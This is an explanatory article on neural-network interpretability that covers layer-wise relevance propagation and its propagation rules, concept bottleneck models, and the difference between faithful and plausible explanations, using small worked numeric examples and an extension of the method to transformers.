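# Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and Concept Bottleneck Models: What They Explain and How Faithfully

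## What makes an explanation of a network's decision faithful

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and concept bottleneck models (CBMs) are two approaches to explaining the decisions of neural networks. Bach, Binder and colleagues proposed LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). It works on an already trained network and divides one prediction among the inputs, giving each pixel or word a share. A CBM is a network that first scores a list of properties with human names, such as "bone spur" for an x-ray or "wing color" for a bird, and then makes its prediction from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern networks.

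Both approaches respond to the practical worry that a network can do well on test data for the wrong reasons. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medical tissue images, which contain artefacts of image quality and labelling that have nothing to do with disease. A network trained on limited data may base its diagnoses on these artefacts. An explanation could expose this before anyone relies on the diagnoses, provided that it correctly describes how the network reached them.

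### A small image classifier

A neural network consists of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels of the training examples.

A simple example is a network that distinguishes a bright bar on the left of an image from a bright bar on the right. The image has four pixels, two by two, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The network has one hidden layer of two neurons. The first neuron adds the two left pixels (weights of +1) and subtracts the two right pixels (weights of −1). The second does the reverse. Both then apply the ReLU (rectified linear unit) function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

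Suppose the left-hand pixels have brightness 0.9 and 0.8, and the right-hand pixels 0.1 and 0.2. The left-bar neuron's sum is 1.4, and the right-bar neuron's is −1.4, which ReLU turns into 0. The output layer then computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The logit for "left bar" is twice the left-bar activation minus the right-bar activation, or 2.8. The logit for "right bar" is twice the right-bar activation minus the left-bar activation, or −1.4. The last step converts the logits into probabilities, giving about 98.5% for "left bar".

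The gradient of a logit contains one slope for each input pixel. The slope is how fast the logit rises or falls as that pixel gets slightly brighter and the others stay the same. Multiplying each slope by its pixel's brightness gives a different list, called gradient × input.

| Pixel | Brightness | Slope of the "left bar" logit | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.9 | +2 | +1.8 |
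| Bottom left | 0.8 | +2 | +1.6 |
| Top right | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Bottom right | 0.2 | −2 | −0.4 |

All four slopes have the same size, although the top-left pixel adds 1.8 to the logit and the top-right pixel takes away only 0.2. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a car detector, where slopes show what would make an image more or less a car rather than what makes it a car. The products in the last column show how much each pixel contributes to the logit, and they add up to its value, 2.8. The paper shows that such products add up to the output in any ReLU network whose neurons have no constant terms.

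VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, passes 50,176 pixels through many layers. When Samek and colleagues gave it consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient of the "barbell" output changed far more quickly than the output itself. Any explanation built directly on that gradient is therefore noisy too. LRP avoids relying on the raw gradient by passing the prediction back through the network one layer at a time.

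### Inputs and concepts

An LRP explanation is a relevance map, which shows how much each input contributed to the prediction. For an image, it is a heatmap in which brighter pixels contributed more. The heatmap does not show what about the bright regions mattered. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this gap with a photograph that a network classified as a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The heatmap highlights the bird's head, particularly the black eye and a red stripe, but leaves unclear whether the network used the stripe's colour, its shape, or both.

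Concept-based explanations fill that gap with named properties. Koh and colleagues trained networks to predict ten clinical concepts from knee x-rays, including bone spurs and joint-space narrowing, and to grade arthritis from those concepts. A radiologist can test whether such a network would still predict severe arthritis with less joint-space narrowing by lowering the score for that concept. However, someone must choose the concepts in advance and, in the original design, experts must label the training images for each concept.

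Explanations also differ in when they are made. A post-hoc explanation comes after training and leaves the model unchanged. A model is interpretable by design if its computation is meant to be readable without a separate explanation. LRP is post-hoc and explains decisions in terms of inputs, while a CBM is interpretable by design and explains them in terms of concepts, but other combinations exist. A short scoring rule over age and number of past offences is interpretable by design and uses inputs as the explanation. TCAV, which *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) describes, is post-hoc and uses concepts. It trains a linear classifier on the activations of one layer, takes the resulting direction to represent a concept, and measures how much that concept matters to a class. Achtibat and colleagues extended LRP to concepts by splitting a relevance map according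 to the hidden units through which the relevance flows. For the Northern Flicker, this showed that the most relevant feature was a dotted texture on the bird's torso, which a single heatmap centred on the head would hardly suggest.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two qualities that researchers on language systems had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model computed. They illustrated the danger of confusing the two with a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual grounds. A clumsy explanation would make the judge wary, but a convincing one would not, even if it were unfaithful.

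An explanation can fit a model's predictions and still be false, even if nobody has cheated. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, but not race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data sets Rudin has used, so a second model, built to explain the first, could reproduce its predictions fairly well from race. The resulting explanation would be that the first model predicts a person's rearrest because that person is black. This would be false, because the first model never used race.

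Rudin suspects that something like this happened with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score widely used in US parole and bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, and it may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal record. This can't be confirmed because the formula is secret.

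Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness when it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness when its intermediate steps match the model's own, layer by layer. The race-based rule reproduces the model's outputs well but not its intermediate steps.

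People cannot tell that an explanation is unfaithful just by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains each output by highlighting words in the text. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the outputs with sensible highlights, distrust the others, and make better decisions as a result, although the highlights had no bearing on what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement of an explanation's quality kept out of any test of its faithfulness. They also exclude correct labels because, they argue, a model's mistakes should be explained as accurately as its successes. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

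What a test should measure instead is less settled. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions beneath the existing tests, and they do not vouch for them:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. A method that explains two such models differently would therefore be unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations that jump about while input and output barely move would fail.
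- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. Erasing the words that an explanation ranks highest should then change the decision.

Rudin's example contradicts the opening assumption, because a model that uses race and one that does not can agree on nearly every prediction. An explanation also only approximates the model and loses information, so a critic who keeps looking can always find an input where the two diverge. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose judging faithfulness by degree, for a particular model and task or a particular region of inputs. Rudin accepts the premise but concludes, more harshly, that if an explanation is right 90% of the time, a user who cannot tell which cases are wrong has no reason to trust it in any. How much that matters surely depends on the use, since having a tenth of the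 maps wrong is tolerable for a developer looking for artefacts in a training set but not for a defendant.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that measuring degrees of faithfulness first requires deciding what the explanation claims about the model. An explanation is faithful if that claim is accurate, but a list of scores does not settle what the claim is. The four-pixel classifier has this problem. The amounts in the table compare each pixel with a black one. If each pixel is compared with a white one instead, the two dark pixels on the right receive 1.8 and 1.6 and the bright ones on the left receive −0.2 and −0.4, which again total 2.8. Both lists are accurate for the same network and image, but the first mainly credits the left half of the picture and the second credits the right half.

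Shanklin and colleagues work through a higher-stakes case. US lenders must give a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the rejection. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the applicant's logit for default by 4, but only when they occur together, while a past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. A group at Wells Fargo proposed selecting reasons by averaging each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be switched on. This method splits the joint effect evenly, 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the logit by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. Whether the notice is faithful depends on whether "principal reason" means the factor with the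 largest share of responsibility or the one whose correction would have the largest effect, which the mathematics cannot settle.

### When a map or a name misreports the model

Some explanations are still wrong under any definition of faithfulness, and LRP and CBMs can go wrong in different ways.

A relevance map can misrepresent the network even when it satisfies conservation. LRP requires total relevance to stay the same from one layer to the next, so that the pixels' shares add up to the logit. Bach and colleagues pointed out that this is not enough, and their counterexample also applies to the four-pixel classifier. If we ignore the signs in the last column of the table and divide the logit in proportion to the sizes alone, the left-hand pixels receive 1.26 and 1.12, and the right-hand pixels 0.14 and 0.28. The shares still add up to 2.8, but all are positive, so the right-hand pixels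 appear to be weak evidence for a left bar when their brightness in fact lowered the logit. A viewer would not notice the error, because the map highlights the left column as expected. Conservation therefore allows many divisions of the same prediction, some of them meaningless, and LRP depends on further rules to choose among them.

The concept scores in a CBM determine its prediction, so a list of them accurately records what the final step used. But a concept's name may not accurately describe what its score encodes. Koh and colleagues treated the validity of changing a score by hand as depending on how well predicted concepts match true ones, which they estimated from accuracy on held-out data. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) object in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a score can predict its concept and also carry other information. In the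 worst case, it could encode the entire input and still satisfy the training objective for its concept.

The left-bar neuron shows how easily this happens. If we use its activation as the score for "bright left column", the image above scores 1.4. Brightening the right-hand pixels to 0.6 and 0.5 lowers the score to 0.6, even though the left column hasn't changed. Both scores are positive, so the neuron would still pass a check that treats any positive score as a detection. But the difference between 1.4 and 0.6 is information about the right column, and the output layer uses it. Researchers call such surplus information leakage. It also spoils the radiologist's experiment with the joint-space score, because changing a leaky score alters more than the property in its name.

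Researchers draw different conclusions about what to build. Samek and colleagues hold that one can explain a trained network, typically the best-performing one available, with techniques such as propagating relevance back through its layers. Rudin holds that decisions with serious consequences call for models that are interpretable by design. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) surveys work that takes a middle course by converting a layer of an existing network into a concept layer. Jacovi and Goldberg would test claims of "inherent interpretability" by the same standards as post-hoc explanations, and would trust neither without such tests.

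## How LRP divides a prediction among its inputs

Bach and colleagues designed LRP for classifiers whose output is positive when an object is present, negative when it is absent, and zero when the classifier is undecided. They thought an explanation should account for the difference between the actual output and zero.

### Why slopes are not enough

Bach and colleagues argue that the gradient at the image cannot do this because it has no direct relation to the size of the output. In the four-pixel classifier, the image that scores 2.8 for "left bar" has the same gradient as a nearly uniform grey image that scores 0.2. Following the gradient may also lead to a local peak or trough where the classifier still gives the same answer, rather than to the boundary where its answer changes, which is the point of interest.

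In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues describe three requirements for a faithful list of shares. The shares should add up, at least approximately, to the output. They should depend on both the input and the model's use of it, so that a feature can matter in one image and not in another. Their signs should also be meaningful. In a classifier for urban scenes, for example, buildings and cars should get positive shares and trees negative ones. A linear model only multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the products, so each product is a share that meets all three requirements. The model's slopes are just its weights, which are the same for every image and meet none of the requirements.

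Deep networks are far from linear, and their slopes can change abruptly between nearly identical images, as they did in the barbell video. Researchers call this shattered gradients. But each layer is almost linear, because it computes weighted sums and passes them through a simple function. LRP therefore applies the linear model's solution to one layer at a time.

### Conservation and messages

Write Rⱼ for the relevance of neuron j. The output neuron's relevance is the logit f(x). Conservation is then the equation

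f(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ = … = Σₚ Rₚ

where j runs over the neurons of one layer, i over the layer below it, and p over the inputs. Bach and colleagues obtain this from two conditions on the individual connections. Let mᵢⱼ be the amount of relevance that neuron j passes down to neuron i, which they call a message.

- Neuron j passes on all its relevance: Σᵢ mᵢⱼ = Rⱼ.
- The relevance of neuron i is the sum of the messages it receives: Rᵢ = Σⱼ mᵢⱼ.

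The messages between two layers add up to the upper layer's total when grouped by sender and to the lower layer's total when grouped by receiver, so the two totals are equal.

These conditions don't determine how large each message is. For that, Bach and colleagues look at what happened during the prediction. Neuron i, with activation aᵢ and weight wᵢⱼ, contributed zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to the sum zⱼ that neuron j computed. The basic rule, now usually called LRP-0, divides neuron j's relevance in proportion to these contributions:

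mᵢⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

The contribution uses both activation and weight because activation alone would assign relevance to features that are present but have no bearing on the class, and weight alone would assign it to features that are absent. A contribution that reduces the size of the sum gets a share of the opposite sign.

The formula does not contain the slope of the activation function, so it also works where there is no slope. Bach and colleagues tried it on an older type of image classifier, which compares small image patches with a vocabulary of prototypes. They trained the classifier to detect polygons and gave it images that also contained circles. One step ranked the prototypes by closeness, so the output jumped when two prototypes swapped ranks. They used a Taylor approximation (explained below) for the final classifier and relevance propagation for all the earlier steps. The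 heatmap was positive near polygons, negative near circles and close to zero on the empty background.

### A network with two inputs

A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and no constant terms can illustrate the rule. Its inputs are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2.

- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂) = 1
- h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂) = 3
- output = 2h₁ + h₂ = 5

The output of 5 consists of 2 from h₁ and 3 from h₂, so these are the relevances of the hidden neurons. Neuron h₁ receives 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂. LRP-0 scales both contributions by the same factor so that they add up to the neuron's relevance of 2, which gives messages of 4 and −2. The contributions to h₂, −1 and 4, already add up to its relevance of 3, so LRP-0 uses them as messages unchanged.

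| | To x₁ | To x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From h₁ | +4 | −2 | 2 |
| From h₂ | −1 | +4 | 3 |
| Relevance of the input | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Gradient × input gives the same answer. The output's slope is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 with respect to x₁ and 2 × (−0.5) + 2 = 1 with respect to x₂. Multiplying the slopes by the inputs gives 3 and 2.

LRP-0 gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient because the activations of the neurons in between cancel. When a ReLU neuron is active, its activation equals its sum zⱼ, and its relevance under LRP-0 is that activation multiplied by the slope of the output with respect to the neuron. Dividing the relevance by zⱼ therefore leaves only slopes and weights, as in an ordinary gradient calculation. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed that the equivalence holds for any network with piecewise linear activations, provided that the calculation includes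 the constant terms, or biases.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that, with other activation functions, LRP follows the same chain of multiplications as the gradient but replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. For an active ReLU, both are 1. For the S-shaped function tanh at an input of 2, the slope is 0.07 and the ratio is 0.48, so the two methods give different maps.

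*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) states the equivalence only for ReLU networks without biases. If h₂ had a bias of 1, the output would be 6. With the bias counted in the denominator, LRP-0 would still give the inputs 3 and 2, like gradient × input, but the remaining 1 would go to the bias and would not appear on the map. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proposes adding such bias terms from every layer to the map. The combined map outlined the object satisfactorily, while the terms from a single layer did not.

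LRP-0 is equivalent to gradient × input in a deep ReLU network, so the objection that gradients are noisy applies to it too. Samek and colleagues accept this and recommend LRP-0 only for simple functions, such as the very top layers of an image classifier. The case for LRP over gradient × input therefore depends on LRP's other rules.

### Rules for weak and opposing contributions

LRP-0 behaves worst when contributions nearly cancel, because a neuron with almost no effect on the output can then send large amounts of relevance to its inputs. If x₂ rises to 3.9, the sum in h₁ is 2 − 1.95 = 0.05 and the neuron's relevance is only 0.1, but its messages to the two inputs are 4 and −3.9.

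The epsilon rule, LRP-ε, adds a small positive number to the denominator (or subtracts it when the sum is negative):

mᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) · Rⱼ

With ε = 0.5, the messages from h₁ shrink to 0.36 and −0.35. h₁ passes on only 9% of its relevance, while h₂, whose sum is now 6.8, passes on 93%. The rule thus reduces the contribution of neurons whose inputs are weak or contradictory, which makes the map sparser. An ε of 0.5 is far larger than usual. Samek and colleagues used 0.001 in a network that processes questions.

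The relevance that ε absorbs is lost, and Bach and colleagues note that a very large ε absorbs all of it. LRP-ε is designed to depart from the conditions on messages, which conserve relevance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, describes LRP as conserving relevance by construction, which is true of those conditions but not of LRP-ε.

Bach and colleagues also proposed an alternative that keeps messages bounded without losing relevance. The alpha-beta rule, LRP-αβ, divides relevance separately among the positive contributions, which add up to zⱼ⁺, and the negative ones, which add up to zⱼ⁻:

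mᵢⱼ = (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

Here zᵢⱼ⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and zᵢⱼ⁻ is the same for negative contributions. The 2015 paper has a plus sign before β and requires α + β = 1, so its β has the opposite sign. The two parameters set how much weight opposing evidence gets. With α = 2 and β = 1, h₁ sends 4 to x₁ and −2 to x₂, while h₂ sends −3 to x₁ and 6 to x₂, giving totals of 1 for x₁ and 4 for x₂. The rule conserves relevance only when a neuron has contributions of both signs, so this calculation keeps LRP-0 for the output neuron, which has only positive ones.

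Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z-plus rule, which ignores opposing contributions. All of h₁'s relevance goes to x₁ and all of h₂'s goes to x₂, so x₁ receives 2 and x₂ receives 3. The rule has no parameters and never turns positive relevance into negative.

The gamma rule, LRP-γ, is a compromise. It increases positive contributions by a factor of 1 + γ and leaves negative ones as they are:

mᵢⱼ = (zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) / (zⱼ + γzⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

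With γ = 1, the contributions to h₁ become 4 and −1, and those to h₂ become −1 and 8. Scaling each pair to sum to its neuron's relevance gives messages of 2.67 and −0.67 from h₁, and −0.43 and 3.43 from h₂. The rule equals LRP-0 when γ = 0 and approaches z-plus as γ grows without limit.

For the original inputs, 1 and 2, the rules give these results, with LRP-0 at the output neuron and the named rule below it:

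| Rule | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.5 | 1.81 | 2.10 | 3.90 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 2.24 | 2.76 | 5 |
| z-plus | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Ignoring opposing contributions makes maps cleaner, but it can also assign relevance to an input that doesn't affect the output. For example, suppose a network has two non-negative inputs, u and v, and outputs ReLU(u + v) − ReLU(v). The output always equals u, so v has no effect. If both inputs are 1, the hidden activations are 2 and 1. The z-plus rule assigns all the relevance to the first neuron, which contributes positively, and then splits it equally between the inputs, so v receives 0.5. LRP-0 assigns v +1 through the first neuron and −1 through the second, which correctly sum to zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists it as a general weakness of LRP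 that some rules can assign relevance to an input the model's output does not depend on.

### What conservation leaves open

LRP-0, LRP-γ and z-plus all assign relevances that sum to the output of 5, but they differ in which input receives more. Setting either input to zero lowers the output to 4, so removing an input doesn't show which one matters more.

This fits the warning by Bach and colleagues that conservation is not enough. They defined LRP as a set of constraints that different algorithms could satisfy with different results. They also suggested requiring that the larger of two contributions that raise a neuron's sum receive at least as much relevance as the smaller. This constraint does not distinguish between the rules here, because each hidden neuron has only one contribution that raises its sum.

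Requiring every share to be non-negative does not help much either. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, give two absurd methods that satisfy both requirements. One spreads the output evenly over all pixels, and the other assigns all of it to the first pixel. For the two-input network, the first method would give 2.5 and 2.5, and the second would give 5 and 0. Montavon and colleagues conclude that nobody can in practice list every property a meaningful heatmap should have, and propose deriving the rules from a mathematical model of the network instead.

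### Deep Taylor Decomposition

The derivation starts from the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point as its value at that point plus, for each input, the slope there multiplied by the change in that input. If the function is zero at the reference point, which is then called a root point, only the products remain, and each one can serve as an input's share of the output.

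A good root point resembles the image but lacks the object the network detects. For a network that detects buildings, Montavon and colleagues imagine the same photograph with the building blurred. Only the building's pixels differ between the two images, so only they receive relevance.

Searching for such a point for a whole network is slow, and Bach and colleagues point out that the search can end at an image that looks the same as the original to a person, which would make the explanation uninformative. A single expansion can also fail on functions as simple as x · y, where the two inputs matter only jointly near the origin.

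Deep Taylor Decomposition avoids the search by making a separate expansion for every neuron. It treats the neuron's relevance as a function of the activations in the layer below, and approximates that function as the neuron's own activation times a constant:

Rⱼ ≈ cⱼ · ReLU(Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ)

In the two-input network this is exact, with a constant of 2 for h₁ and 1 for h₂. In deeper networks the "constant" varies with the activations, but only weakly, according to Montavon and colleagues. An active ReLU neuron is linear, so its expansion has no higher-order terms.

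To find a root, start at the actual activations and move along some direction v until the neuron's sum reaches zero. With no bias, moving a distance t lowers the sum by t · Σₕ vₕwₕⱼ, where h runs over all the neurons that feed neuron j. The sum therefore reaches zero at t = zⱼ / Σₕ vₕwₕⱼ. By then activation i has changed by t · vᵢ. Multiplying this change by the slope, cⱼwᵢⱼ, and replacing cⱼzⱼ with Rⱼ gives

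mᵢⱼ = (vᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₕ vₕwₕⱼ) · Rⱼ

The same formula holds with a negative bias. Every choice of direction therefore produces a propagation rule. For h₂, which computes −x₁ + 2x₂ and has a relevance of 3, four directions from the point (1, 2) lead to these rules:

| How the search moves | Root point | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks both inputs in proportion | (0, 0) | −1 | 4 | LRP-0 |
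| Shrinks x₂ at twice the proportional rate of x₁ | (0.57, 0.29) | −0.43 | 3.43 | LRP-γ, γ = 1 |
| Shrinks only x₂, the supporting input | (1, 0.5) | 0 | 3 | z-plus |
| Takes the shortest route to a root | (1.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 2.4 | w² |

The w² rule in the last row divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights.

The root points show what each rule compares the input with. LRP-0 compares it with an input of zero. Samek and colleagues attribute the noise in LRP-0 maps to how far this reference point is from the input, since a distant point is likely to bring irrelevant factors into the explanation. The z-plus rule uses a reference point that keeps x₁ unchanged and reduces x₂ just enough to deactivate the neuron.

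LRP-ε also fits the scheme, but its reference point lies slightly short of the root. For h₂ with ε = 0.5, the point is (0.14, 0.29), where the neuron still has an activation of 0.43, which equals the relevance that the rule absorbs. The alpha-beta rule has no such derivation except when it reduces to z-plus.

A root point should also be an input that the neuron could receive. ReLU activations cannot be negative, so the z-plus rule restricts the search to non-negative values. The w² rule suits inputs that can take any value. For pixels, which have a minimum and a maximum, Montavon and colleagues derived the z^B rule, which limits the search to that range.

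The z-plus, w² and z^B rules provably conserve relevance and keep it positive in networks with one hidden layer and no positive biases, if the inputs lie in the range each rule assumes. In an experiment, such a network was trained to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. The relevance that Deep Taylor Decomposition assigned to the inputs added up to the network's output, whereas a single Taylor expansion of the whole network around the nearest root lost a large fraction of the output.

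For larger networks that others had trained, Montavon and colleagues treated positive biases as extra neurons that could receive relevance. LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 worked well for one image classifier, CaffeNet, but gave overly sparse maps for another, GoogleNet. Deep Taylor maps looked similar in every setting, but the LRP maps were sharper and put less relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. They left the reason for this to future work. These were judgements of how the maps looked, so they are evidence more of plausibility than of faithfulness.

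The derivation gives a rationale for the rules, but that rationale is disputed. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) proves that if the root points stay fixed when a layer's input changes slightly, the derivation yields a form of gradient × input.

### Different rules at different depths

Researchers rarely use one rule for a whole image classifier. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019) shows why, using the VGG-16 classifier's scores for two classes, "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog". With either LRP-0 or LRP-αβ in every layer, the heatmaps for the cat and the dog differed little or not at all. The LRP-0 heatmaps also contained noise from shattered gradients. The paper recommends combining rules, an approach known as composite LRP.

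A common combination for image classifiers, which Samek and colleagues describe, follows the structure of the network:

- **Top layers.** The layers nearest the output, where every neuron connects to every neuron below, use LRP-ε. It removes weak and contradictory contributions while keeping evidence for and against the class.
- **Convolutional layers.** These layers, which apply the same small pattern detectors all over the image, use LRP-γ or LRP-αβ. So many of them lie on top of one another that separating the positive and negative effects of each pixel is difficult. Favouring positive contributions assigns relevance to groups of pixels instead.
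- **The input layer.** Pixels use z^B, and inputs without fixed limits use w².

The input layer needs its own rule partly because LRP-γ and LRP-αβ assume non-negative inputs, while many networks rescale pixels to include negative values. Inputs of zero are also a problem. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) points out that LRP-ε can never assign them relevance, which biases the explanation. In the four-pixel classifier, for example, a completely black right-hand column would receive no relevance, even though its darkness helps make the image a left bar.

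The z^B rule corrects this by measuring each pixel from the limit that would count most against the neuron. If l and h are the lowest and highest possible pixel values, it divides relevance in proportion to

xᵢwᵢⱼ − l · wᵢⱼ⁺ − h · wᵢⱼ⁻

where wᵢⱼ⁺ and wᵢⱼ⁻ are the positive and negative parts of the weight. For the earlier image of a left bar, the left-hand pixels receive 0.74 and 0.66. The right-hand pixels also receive 0.74 and 0.66, because they are as close to black as the others are to white. Gradient × input gave them −0.2 and −0.4. Both maps add up to 2.8, but one counts the darkness on the right as evidence for a left bar and the other counts the little brightness there as evidence against it.

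Some networks also multiply activations together, a step that none of these rules covers. In an LSTM, a network that reads sequences such as sentences, "gate" neurons control how much of a signal passes through by multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1. Researchers have proposed giving all the relevance to the signal, splitting it equally between the signal and the gate, or dividing it in proportion to their activations. Samek and colleagues report that giving it all to the signal clearly worked best in tests on standard LSTMs. The attention layers of transformers need separate rules.

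Samek and colleagues tested a combination of rules on a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes of geometric shapes. They used LRP-ε and the signal rule for the question, and z-plus for the image. For each question, they recorded the three words with the most relevance. On counting questions, the most frequent of these words were "what", "how" and "many" with LRP, and "things", "objects" and "the" with gradient × input. The LRP words are better indicators of a counting question, but this shows only that LRP picked the words a person would expect. The network may have recognised counting questions in some other way.

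*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) independently supports LRP-γ. It tested γ from 0 to 0.25, and in the limit of infinite γ, by checking whether relevance fell on the part of the image that contained the class. Higher values did well at every depth of the two networks tested. The paper proposes that this is because LRP-ε already locates the class well at the final layer, and LRP-γ preserves the signs of those relevances down to the pixels by suppressing negative contributions.

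*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) criticizes LRP for requiring users to adjust the parameters, mix the rules, or both, for each data set. Samek and colleagues consider this flexibility useful. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they suggest starting with z-plus in every hidden layer, which leaves nothing to tune. If the task has an objective measure of explanation quality, they suggest searching for the combination that scores best. The best choice varies. In ordinary image classifiers, z-plus tends to highlight too much, but it outperformed a combination of LRP-αβ and LRP-ε on the image side of the question-answering network.

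The choice can change the conclusion drawn from a map as well as its appearance. In the two-input network, x₁ has more relevance than x₂ when γ is below about 0.34 and less when γ is above that value.

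## How LRP was adapted to transformers

The rules described so far assume that a layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image classifiers, contain two operations that break this assumption. Attention multiplies one signal by another, and layer normalization divides a signal by a number computed from that signal. In both cases the multiplier depends on the input, so part of the prediction could arguably be attributed to it.

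### Attention and layer normalization

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Attention passes information between tokens. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a match score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. A layer usually does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads.

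Suppose an attention head's query, keys and values are single numbers, and its output is also the logit. The query is 1, and the two tokens it can attend to have keys of 1.1 and 0 and values of 4 and 0. The match scores are 1.1 and 0, softmax turns them into weights of about 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 0.75 × 4 = 3.

Gradient × input assigns a total of 4.6 rather than 3. The first value has a slope of 0.75, so it receives 3. The query and the first key each receive another 0.8, because the output also rises when they match better and the first token gets more weight. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, trace the discrepancy to the covariance between the match scores and the token representations they weight. The covariance is rarely zero, because the scores are computed from those same tokens. Some heads therefore count for too much in the explanation and others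 for too little.

Layer normalization has the opposite effect. It subtracts the mean from a list of activations and divides by their standard deviation, so 1 and 3 become −1 and 1, and so do 2 and 6. Since doubling the input changes nothing, the products of slopes and activations cancel out. In practice the layer adds a tiny constant ε to the variance, Var, to avoid dividing by zero, and Ali and colleagues prove that the fraction of relevance that survives is

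1 − Var / (Var + ε)

When layer normalization has a variance of 1 and an ε of one millionth, gradient × input passes only about a millionth of the relevance back through it. In a transformer trained on handwritten digits, the gradient × input totals were almost anticorrelated with the outputs they should have matched.

### Treating the multipliers as constants

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) had already applied LRP to transformers, but only to measure the relevance of attention heads, so it stopped before reaching the input. Ali and colleagues wanted the relevance of the input tokens. For each input, they treat the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalization as constants. This makes both layers linear, so LRP-0 applies. In the small example, the first value receives all 3 units of relevance, and the query and keys receive none.

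The method needs little new code. A programmer marks the two quantities as constants and runs gradient × input on the modified network, which takes no longer than on the original network. Arras, Puri and colleagues point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) that fixing the attention weights is the same as giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, which is the rule that worked best in standard LSTMs.

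Ali and colleagues tested the two changes separately on nine tasks. Starting from an empty input, they added tokens (or parts of a graph) in order of relevance and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. On SST-2, a set of movie reviews, gradient × input scored 0.847. Holding only the attention weights constant raised this to 0.855, holding only the normalization divisor constant raised it to 0.907, and doing both gave 0.908. The normalization rule also produced most of the gain on the other eight tasks. On IMDB, another review dataset, holding only the attention weights constant made the result slightly worse. These results support the normalization rule much more strongly than the attention rule.

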